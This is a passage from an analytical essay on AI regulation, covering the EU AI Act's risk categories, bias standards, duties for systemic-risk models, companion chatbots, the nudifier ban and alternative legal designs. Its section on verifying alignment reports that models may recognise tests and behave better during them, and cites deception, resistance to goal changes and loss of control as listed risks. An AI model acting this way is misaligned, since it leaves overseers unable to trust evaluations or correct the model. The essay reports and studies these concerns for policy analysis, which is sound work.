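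The EU Charter forbids discrimination, and Article 10 of the Act turns that into a duty to examine data for possible biases. An engineer still needs a standard on bias to specify which groups to compare, how many test applications to use for each, which metric to calculate and which result requires a change. As the shortlisting example showed, the same tool can satisfy equal opportunity and fail demographic parity. If the standard requires equal opportunity, a private committee has settled a disputed question of equality for every employer in the EU. If it lets each provider choose, a provider can pick the metric on which its tool does best, and the standard ensures only that the provider records its choice.

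Difficulties of this kind probably explain part of the delay in producing the standards, along with the time needed to reach consensus among national delegations. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers how a company organises itself, so it may make a provider more careful, but it doesn't specify how fair a hiring tool must be.

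Besides the delay, Smuha and Yeung object that the EU has handed the protection of fundamental rights to standards bodies that are not equipped for it. Large companies dominate the committees because participation takes time and money that most civil society groups lack. Committee members are mainly engineers and computer scientists, who seldom know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. Neither Parliament nor the member states have a binding veto over the standards, and the Commission's influence is mostly limited to checking whether a finished standard meets its request. Readers have also usually had to pay for standards, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had to give free access to four harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

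Defenders can point out that the presumption is rebuttable and that the Court of Justice can interpret standards. If standards are late or poor, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Without standards, each provider would decide for itself what counts as acceptable bias, and elected politicians still would not. That is worse for applicants than a committee's decision, which at least applies to everyone and can be read by critics.

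This reply is a good argument for having standards, but not for letting the people who write them make the value choices. Legislators, or the Commission after a public consultation, could set the metric and the limit and leave only the method of measurement to the standards bodies.

### The duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines. No harmonised standard explains them, and the European Parliament's research service reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. For now, the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explains them instead. Providers that follow it don't get the presumption of compliance that a standard would give, and Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

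A provider that signs the Code first writes a framework that describes how it will manage risk. It must then complete a full assessment at least before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk through research, model evaluations and estimates of probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the framework sets out.
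4. If they are not, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they decide whether their model poses such a risk on a systemic scale. Before releasing a model, providers send the AI Office a report on the assessment, according to the law firm BCLP.

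According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved fundamental rights from the core list to the group that providers address only if they find such a risk. The drafters reasoned that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, so the companies that build products on those models should be responsible. That makes sense for the ranking tool, whose provider has the high-risk duties. It gives much less protection to people affected by a product that is not on the high-risk list, because then perhaps neither company has a specific duty to examine the product's effect on their rights.

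These duties have more to do with how a system behaves than most of Articles 9 to 15, because they require the provider to test what the model does. The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one the provider has already shown to be safe, or the provider looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. But here too, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk, carries out most of the assessment and concludes that its own model may go on sale.

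### Where the law names alignment

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not mention alignment. The word appears in recital 110, on general-purpose models, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but does not impose duties of its own.

"Human intent" is also narrower than society's values. A hiring tool that favours people with few alternatives at an employer's request is aligned with the employer's intent. The recital is mainly about models that escape their developers' or users' control, but a society can also have reason to worry about models that follow instructions.

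The Code of Practice goes further, defining loss of control in its first appendix as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause. The appendix also lists a model's tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent and, as a separate item, misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights. Other tendencies on the list include deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and acting without reasonable regard for the law.

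EU rules do address alignment, at least for the most capable models, but their requirements are limited. The provider has to consider misalignment as a possible source of large-scale harm and reduce the resulting risk to a level it can justify as acceptable, but it does not have to show that the model is aligned. Under the Code, the risk levels a provider uses to decide what is acceptable must be defined by the model's capabilities, and may also include its tendencies. A provider could therefore properly conclude that a badly aligned model poses an acceptable risk because it cannot yet do much damage.

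### Can an outsider verify alignment?

Anthropic published an assessment of this kind in August 2026, under its own safety policy and outside the EU's procedures. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Anthropic contends that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment should cause little harm, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and security would probably limit the damage from some of the remaining cases. It also lists weaknesses in this argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

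Anthropic's report discloses far more than most companies do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The post also says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in an automated safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had failed to notice for eleven months. A company can therefore describe a safeguard honestly and still be wrong about whether it is working.

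METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

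The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged an argument without testing the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. "Confidently ruling out" misalignment is also a stricter standard than the Code's, which asks for acceptable risk, so Anthropic's models could meet the Code's standard even if everything in the review is correct.

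For the same reason, the review helps in judging how much compliance contributes to safety. A finding of low risk that rests on limited capabilities no longer applies when the company trains a more capable model. To reach the same finding for that model, the company would need better evidence of alignment or better safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found weak. An authority that only checked whether Anthropic had identified its risks, run its evaluations and documented its reasoning would probably have been satisfied despite those weaknesses.

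More access helps to some extent. Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that since October 2026 six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

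The evaluators only partly agreed with the company. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

The AI Office has more legal power than METR. It can compel providers to cooperate and can evaluate models itself, whereas METR depends on agreements with the companies it reviews. Signatories to the Code must also give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks.

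However, legal powers do not supply a method for measuring safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that plans for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" AI safety are premature in one respect, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, and wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop proper standards.

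The hiring tool is easier to check than a frontier model. An inspector could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the man ranks higher. The test would miss subtler discrimination, such as marking applicants down for career breaks, but the inspector could vary those too, and anyone could repeat the test. If such a tool reaches the market and treats women unfairly, it is probably because nobody had to run the test or nobody had set a limit. With a frontier model, the AI Office could have every document and full access and still have no agreed test for whether the model will behave as well in use as it did under examination.

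## What happens when a harm fits no category?

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't protect people from systems outside the high-risk category. Legislators deliberately excluded some of these systems from the Act. Others are in its lowest tier because their use is not on any of its lists.

### What the stricter categories leave out

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military drone that chooses its own targets is in none of its risk categories, although few uses of AI could do graver harm. Legislators excluded these systems for legal reasons, not because they thought the risk was low. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exclusion covers only exclusive use, so the Act does apply to a city police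 force's use of surveillance software that a company built for the army.

The lowest tier is much larger. For systems in this tier, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct, beyond the general duty to support staff's understanding of AI. Legislators knew that systems outside the high-risk category can still do harm. Recital 9 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, whose biases can keep certain groups from public services. The amendment therefore lets providers of such tools use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. But under the new Article 4a, this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems such as CV rankers, by contrast, will have to check their data for it.

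Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues counted 87 requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, none of which apply to a system just below the high-risk line. Income tax usually avoids such a jump by applying the higher rate only to income above the threshold. The transparency duties in Article 50 do not fill the gap, because they apply to systems that interact with people or generate content, whatever their risk. Slightly underestimating a system's risk can therefore remove nearly all the protection the Act would have given.

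Other laws still apply to AI systems that are not classed as high-risk. Under Article 2, the AI Act leaves EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety in place, and lets member states protect workers more strictly. An applicant whom the fixed-points spreadsheet rejects can sue for discrimination. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries that defective software causes. However, to sue or claim compensation, people have to notice the harm and connect it to the system, whereas the high-risk duties require the provider to look for problems before anyone is hurt.

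### Which category covers a companion chatbot?

Companion chatbots are apps that play a friend, partner or confidant and remember the user between conversations. One worry is that people become emotionally dependent on them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day also reported being lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

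Suppose a woman downloads such an app, and six months later she spends four hours a day with it and has stopped seeing her friends. The strictest category that might cover the app is the ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). The ban applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

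If the company designed the character to plead with users who try to leave, an authority could argue that the pleading is a manipulative technique. It would have to show that the pleading, rather than her own liking for the app, kept the user there, and that losing touch with friends is a significant harm. If the character is just warm, attentive and available at any hour, there may be no manipulative technique, yet the user could become just as dependent. Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That ban would help a 13-year-old user more than a lonely adult.

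None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companionship, but the app could still be high-risk if it uses emotion recognition, which the annex lists. The Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice but not the meaning of typed words. An app that detects sadness in the woman's voice would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that detects it in what she types would not, although either could use that information to keep her talking.

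Article 50 requires the provider to make sure she knows she is talking to a machine. She knew that when she downloaded the app, so the duty does little about her dependence. If the app runs on one of the most capable models, the model's maker must also assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. That duty covers only manipulation on a large scale, and a companion app can run on a much smaller model. The Act may therefore ban the most manipulative version of the app, but it requires little more than disclosure from most other versions.

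Italy's data protection authority has already used privacy law against one of these apps, Replika. It blocked the app from processing Italian users' data in 2023 and fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The EU's privacy rules apply to almost any company that handles personal data, so the authority did not need to place Replika in a risk category first. But a company could follow those rules and still sell an app that makes adults dependent on it.

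California wrote a law for these products. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do: give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and many video game characters. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
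- have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

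California's law sets far more specific requirements for such an app than the EU AI Act does, particularly for a user in crisis. It does less about dependence than about crises. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction. The remaining break reminders are only for minors, so the woman in the example would get hardly more help with her dependence in California than in the EU. A law written for a particular product can still omit the hardest part of the problem, often because that part makes the product profitable.

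### How the EU can change its lists

The EU could respond by classifying companion chatbots as high-risk. Article 7 sets out eleven criteria for adding a use to Annex III, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how vulnerable the people affected are, whether they can reverse the outcome, how large the benefits are and whether other EU law already offers a remedy. Companion chatbots would meet several of these criteria. But the Commission cannot add them by itself, because they fit none of the areas already listed in Annex III.

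The procedure depends on what needs to change.

| Change | Procedure | Main condition or review |
|---|---|---|
| Add a use to Annex III | Delegated act | Existing area; risk at least as great as that of listed uses |
| Remove a use from Annex III | Delegated act | No significant risk any longer; no fall in overall protection |
| Add an area to Annex III | Full amendment | Commission reviews the need by August 2028, then every four years |
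| Add a banned practice | Full amendment | Commission reviews the need every year |

A delegated act is a law that the Commission adopts under powers Parliament and the Council have given it. Either Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. A full amendment needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to signature.

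The reviews under Article 112 produce reports, which do not change the law by themselves. The reviews also depend on evidence that authorities may not yet have, as the Commission's first yearly report shows. Harm from an unlisted use is especially easy to miss because the Act does not require providers of systems for such uses to report serious incidents.

### The ban on nudifiers

The EU has completed one amendment to its list of bans, concerning "nudifiers", tools that turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic nude. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its Grok chatbot in late December 2025. Within days, people were using it on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users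 made at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January, The Next Web reported.

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 without such a ban. The Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

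Counting from the first days of January, the ban took about six months to pass and eleven to take effect. That is fast for an EU law, partly because legislators were already considering a bill to amend the Act. But an app called DeepNude had drawn worldwide attention in June 2019, nearly two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Counting from then, the ban took almost seven and a half years to take effect. The negotiators of the original Act could have banned such tools but chose to require labels on deep fakes instead, so slow procedure was not the obstacle for much of that time.

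The EU AI Act's categories were a poor fit for fake nude images of real people. The ban on manipulation concerns people whose decisions a system distorts, but a woman shown in a fake nude may never have used the system or made a decision it influenced. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, has no area that covers image generation. Article 50 requires synthetic images to be marked and labelled, but a fake nude humiliates the woman it depicts even when it is labelled.

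This was a gap in the Act, not in the law as a whole. The Commission's spokesperson called the Grok images "clearly illegal", and criminal law already covered some of this conduct. The ban adds a duty on the company that makes the tool. It applies to systems intended to produce such images and, more unusually, to systems for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This avoids much of the weakness of categories based on intended purpose, because a maker of general image software can't escape the ban by saying that it intended something else. It has to train its model to refuse such requests, filter the output or take other effective measures, and respond when users get round them.

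The new ban also has limits. Recital 12 excludes realistic images that show partial nudity but no intimate parts or explicit activity, so a tool that makes images of a colleague in a bikini without her consent can stay on the market under this rule. The Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who makes such an image at home does not break the Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

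In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's draft law had no date for a vote. The gap probably matters less for Grok than for small nudifier apps, because under the amendment the AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms such as X, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

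### Postponing the high-risk duties

The law that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products. Critics attacked the delay from opposite sides.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo praises the nudifier ban, which she says "closes a real gap". She argues that the rest of the amendment mostly postponed the Act's problems, because its main faults are in its design. In her view, the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and overburdens their providers. The technical standards are meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing, so a standard that works in one may be nearly useless in another. Few outside bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. A company that couldn't tell which assessment it needed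 in 2026 may be just as unsure in 2027, and this uncertainty favours firms with enough lawyers to manage it.

Rights groups focus on the people affected. *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, urged Parliament and the Council to reject the law, and the German group AlgorithmWatch published the same criticism. EDRi objects that employers, police forces and welfare offices already use AI in sensitive decisions, so each month of delay leaves these uses without rules on risk management, documentation or human oversight. It accepts that the harm from nudifiers is severe, but argues that a "headline ban" should not distract from the wider rollback. It also complains that legislators ignored the Act's procedure for reviewing the bans. That complaint is weaker, because the yearly review can only recommend changes and the Commission's first review recommended none.

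Raposo and EDRi disagree about whether the duties are too heavy, but they can both be right about the delay. Providers will still face the same difficult rules when it ends, and job applicants will go without the rules' protection until then. The exemption for existing systems strengthens EDRi's point, because the delay gives more hiring tools time to qualify.

Whether the delay was necessary is also disputed. One official reason was that standards were late, but Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary and the Act can legally apply without them. The Act cannot work without national authorities, however, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name theirs, according to an industry group quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Caroli adds that an amendment changing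 only the dates could have passed in as little as a couple of months. By combining the delay with other changes, the Commission left companies unsure until days before the original deadline whether it would still apply.

### Colorado abandons its high-risk category

Colorado went further and replaced its categories before they took effect. In May 2024 it became the first American state to enact a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The law defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. According to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*, developers and users of these systems would have had to assess risks, take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination and publish information about their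 use of AI.

Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI Act from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the term "high-risk". The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that an organisation must give notice when it uses such technology. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation must also describe the technology's role in plain language and let the person ask it to correct wrong data. A rejected job applicant would learn that a tool had influenced the decision. But the new law drops the old duty to take reasonable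 steps against discrimination, so the employer might not have checked whether the tool ranks women lower.

Colorado's replacement law may be broader than the EU AI Act in one respect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the technology need only process personal data and use "computation" to produce an output such as a score or ranking. On that wording, even the fixed-points spreadsheet could count, subject to the law's exceptions. Colorado still uses categories, listing fields such as hiring and housing, but it no longer calls them high-risk, and it attaches lighter duties to them.

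The lighter duties did not end the requests for delay. Colorado published draft rules for the new law in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before applying them, or to allow a grace period. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw reasonably argues that companies cannot plan around rules finalized just before they apply, but businesses could say the same about almost any new law.

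### Are categories to blame for the delay?

California offers a rough comparison because it had no list of high-risk uses to amend before regulating companion chatbots. Concern about these chatbots spread in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. California's law, SB 243, took effect about fourteen months later, compared with eleven months for the EU's nudifier ban after the Grok scandal. Two cases prove little, but these give no reason to think the EU's existing categories slowed it down.

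Categories matter more while legislators are deciding. Under a closed list, a provider has no duty to look for a harm that the list omits, so people depend on whatever general law happens to cover it, as Replika's users in Italy did. The EU made this worse by closing the areas of Annex III as well as the uses within them. If Article 7 let the Commission add an area, subject to the same veto by Parliament and the Council, companion chatbots could join the high-risk list within months of a decision. But the Commission could then extend heavy duties to whole new fields without Parliament voting in favour.

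The postponements have more to do with the duties than with the lists. Companies needed no harmonised standard to comply with the nudifier ban, and it took effect about four months after the amending law entered into force. The Act's original bans applied after six months. The high-risk duties for Annex III will apply more than three years after the Act entered into force, because they need standards, guidance, authorities and, for some products, accredited assessors. A gentler step would require extending some of those duties to lower-risk systems. That might give more people some protection, but the simplest duties, such as testing a hiring tool for bias and publishing the result, could start long before the rest.

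## Would another legal design secure these goals better?

Like the EU AI Act's categories, any alternative has to reach the systems that do harm and make them safer, fairer or better aligned with society's values. The CV-ranking tool that learned from managers who preferred men is a useful test case. The Act already classes it as high-risk, so an alternative should do at least as much as the Act does for the women the tool ranks too low.

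### Rights that apply at every risk level

A woman who loses a job because of the tool can already sue for sex discrimination. EU law forbids employers to discriminate, whether they rely on a trained model, the fixed-points spreadsheet or a recruiter's hunch. Within the fields it covers, non-discrimination law therefore applies to more systems than the high-risk category does.

Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* why such a case is hard to win. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. Even if the tool's provider deletes the applicants' sex from the data, women may still rank lower because the tool marks down career breaks. That is more likely to be indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The applicant must first produce evidence of that disadvantage, but she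 knows only about her own rejection, and the employer holds everyone else's results. The law sets no fixed threshold for how large the disadvantage must be. It also tends to consider one characteristic at a time, so it is hard to apply to a tool that marks down only older women.

If she gets that far, the employer can argue that the tool is a proportionate way to find the best-qualified candidate. Saving money is not enough, and the employer must show that no less discriminatory method would have worked as well. The right is therefore quite strong once the facts are known, but applicants rarely know them. The AI Act's high-risk category can support this older right, since its duties provide technical documentation, logs and a right to an explanation.

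A rights-based law can also impose duties before anyone is harmed. The GDPR does this by requiring almost every organisation that handles personal data to follow principles such as collecting no more data than it needs and deleting data it no longer uses. In *The AI Act*, which works from 2023 drafts of the law, Mantelero (2025) objects that the law has no comparable principles and concentrates on reducing risk. Parliament had proposed some principles for all AI systems, but the final Act includes them only in a recital.

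Mantelero admits that most proposed AI principles are vague and overlap with existing law. A general duty of fairness would cover the companion chatbot as well as the hiring tool, but the chatbot's maker would still have to guess whether a character that is affectionate at all hours breaches that duty.

### A test instead of a list

*Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (Cabral, *Nordic Journal of European Law*, 2025) proposes that each provider assess its own system's effects on fundamental rights to determine whether the high-risk duties apply. The Act already requires some deployers of high-risk systems to complete a similar exercise, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the proposal, uses now in Annex III would be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only on the grounds in Article 6(3).

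The proposal would change little for the hiring tool, which is on the list and profiles people. It matters for products that the list omits, such as a companion chatbot. The chatbot's maker would have to consider whether users become dependent on it, and the chatbot could be classed as high-risk without any change to the Act.

Cabral argues that a flexible test would be more predictable for businesses than a list, although lawyers usually defend lists because businesses can plan around them. Under a list, a company may spend years developing an unlisted product, then face duties nobody foresaw when legislators react to a scandal, much as they did with general-purpose models. A flexible test would need amending less often. The argument is fair for new kinds of product. But a company building a CV ranker can plan more easily around a published entry than around a test that two honest assessors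 may answer differently, so it helps that Cabral keeps the list as a presumption.

The obvious objection is that providers would classify themselves. Cabral gives three replies:

- The presumption would preserve the protection that people have now.
- Cooperation with providers, together with enforcement, would limit abuse.
- A provider that finds itself outside a closed list has no reason to do more, whereas under a test it might add safeguards to stay below the line.

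The first and third replies are sound. The second depends on authorities finding out about the assessments. New York employers also decided for themselves whether the city's hiring law applied, and outsiders could not tell who was complying. Providers would therefore need to register negative results too, as the Act requires of those who claim the Article 6(3) exemption. The register would fill with trivial entries if makers of desk-booking tools had to do this, and exempting them would create another category, though a much broader one than Annex III.

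Cabral's test would probably miss fewer harmful systems than the present list, but it would not make a correctly classified hiring tool any fairer, because the same duties would apply.

### Is the system acceptable to the people it affects?

Mantelero mainly objects that the Act takes an AI system as given and deals only with reducing its risks. He would first ask whether the community where it will operate finds it acceptable, and whether its design reflects that community's values. He argues that European debate before 2021 was closer to this view, but that legislators set it aside. They wanted to protect a young industry in which Europe had few strong companies, and lawmakers have often tolerated side effects in a technology's early years. His example is steam power, which caused explosions long before strict liability became common.

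His proposal combines independent experts, developers committed to using the results, and active participation by the people affected. The experts would identify the values at stake, and participants would check and add to their findings. For the hiring tool, a panel might include an employment lawyer, staff representatives and recent applicants. They might accept automatic ranking for a post with 2,000 applicants but reject it for apprenticeships. They could also object to instructing the tool to favour applicants with few alternatives to a badly paid job. Such an instruction may not break any discrimination law, so the panel could address a question of value alignment that neither rights nor risk duties settle.

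Mantelero recognises that this kind of assessment has no widely shared benchmark comparable to human rights, and that a panel's membership influences its conclusions. An employer that appointed the panel could choose sympathetic members. A majority could also accept a tool that works badly for a minority, so rights would have to limit what a panel may approve.

He warns that projects that ignore local values are likely to fail, and cites Sidewalk Toronto, a high-tech district planned by a sister company of Google. The company abandoned the project in 2020 after long disputes over data, though it blamed economic uncertainty. Even if public opposition did end the project, job applicants have much less power than city residents, because they need the job and so use the employer's tool even if they object to it.

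A questionnaire takes less time and money than a panel, but the self-assessment list that the Commission's expert group published in 2020 had only four questions about effects on society and democracy. Mantelero thinks checklists of this kind leave little room for thinking about values. Nobody would convene a panel for a desk-booking tool, but the high-risk category could be used to select the systems that deserve one. Mantelero himself presents panels as a way to complement the Act.

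### Managing risk without fixed categories

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer management-based regulation of AI, in which the law requires a firm to study the risks of its own activities, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Food companies already do this when they identify where bacteria could survive in their production line and decide how to monitor those points. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules, the "guardrails" of their title.

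For the hiring tool, the result would look much like the risk management that Article 9 of the AI Act already requires. The Act therefore combines guardrail-like bans with a leash for high-risk systems.

Without the categories, every provider would have to look for harm from its system. The duty could grow with the danger, so that the maker of the desk-booking tool would write half a page while the maker of the CV ranker would test its data thoroughly. The duty would also cover the companion chatbot's maker, which has little duty to look for harm now.

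Coglianese and Crum stress that a leash protects people only if someone keeps a firm grip on it. An authority with 25 staff cannot closely supervise thousands of providers at once, so it would have to rank them and inspect the riskiest first. It would still be sorting by risk, but an inspection ranking is easier to correct than a legal category.

This is an advantage over Annex III, but a firm could still manage a risk diligently and accept too much of it. Preventing that would require a guardrail, meaning a limit set by someone outside the firm. There is a good case for having one for harms as well understood as sex discrimination in hiring.

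### Liability after harm

Courts can award damages for negligence without a list of dangerous systems. They ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Under one well-known American version of this test, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose a bias test costs €20,000 and an untested CV ranker has a 10 per cent chance of causing applicants €1 million in losses. The expected loss is €100,000, so the provider should have run the test. If a program that only schedules interviews has the same chance of causing €5,000 in losses, the expected loss is €500 and the test is not worth its cost. The standard adjusts to each system, which no category can do.

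Herbosch uses liability law to show that the AI Act is too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. The Act puts the same duties on every high-risk system, including those that pose little danger in their setting, but not on systems outside the category that can do similar harm. It also treats accuracy, human oversight and explainability as separate requirements, whereas a court deciding liability can accept a weaker explanation from a system that is extremely accurate.

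But deterrence depends on successful claims. If only one in fifty of those losses led to compensation, the provider of the CV ranker would expect to pay €2,000 and would save money by skipping the €20,000 test. In hiring, the share may be even lower, because an applicant has to show that she would probably have got the job. The EU's new product liability directive does not help much, because discrimination alone does not create liability under it, according to one of its recitals. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but withdrew it in 2025. Liability also deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets.

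Herbosch would keep the general law of liability and discrimination and add a few inexpensive procedural duties, mainly to keep good documentation and make clear who is responsible. These are the parts of the AI Act that most help victims prove a claim. Lawmakers need not limit them to high-risk systems, but applying them to everyone is easier to justify the less they cost to meet.

### Legal alignment

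All of these designs set rules for companies, while legal alignment concerns how the AI system itself behaves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and describes three ways to do this.

Suppose the hiring tool is now an agent built on a language model. A manager writes, "Find me five good people, and leave out women who might have a baby soon." An agent that only followed its user would do both. One approach is to design the agent to follow the laws that bind a human recruiter, whether or not those laws apply to software. It would then search for five good candidates but refuse to exclude the women.

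Another approach borrows methods of legal interpretation. An agent told to "treat applicants fairly" could work out what this requires by comparing the situation with decided cases and considering the purpose of the instruction, as a judge might. The remaining approach copies legal relationships. An employee who recruits for a company must stay within the authority the company has given and ask when instructions are unclear. An agent built on the same model would not favor candidates from a job site that pays its developer a commission.

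*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) makes a similar case by dividing the alignment problem into four parts. Developers need to keep a system under control, settle whose goals it serves, work out what that person wants, and decide what it should refuse to do. Lawyers have dealt with versions of all four for centuries, because employers, clients and business partners also rely on people whose work they can't fully supervise. Contracts, for example, carry an implied requirement to act reasonably, so an agent told to fill a job as fast as possible would not call 5,000 strangers at three in the morning, even though nobody had told it not to.

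In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a stricter version called law-following AI. According to Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they would require an AI agent to obey the law even against the wishes of the person it works for. They fear a market for "AI henchmen" that would serve their owners whatever the law says. They would also make the agents themselves "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights.

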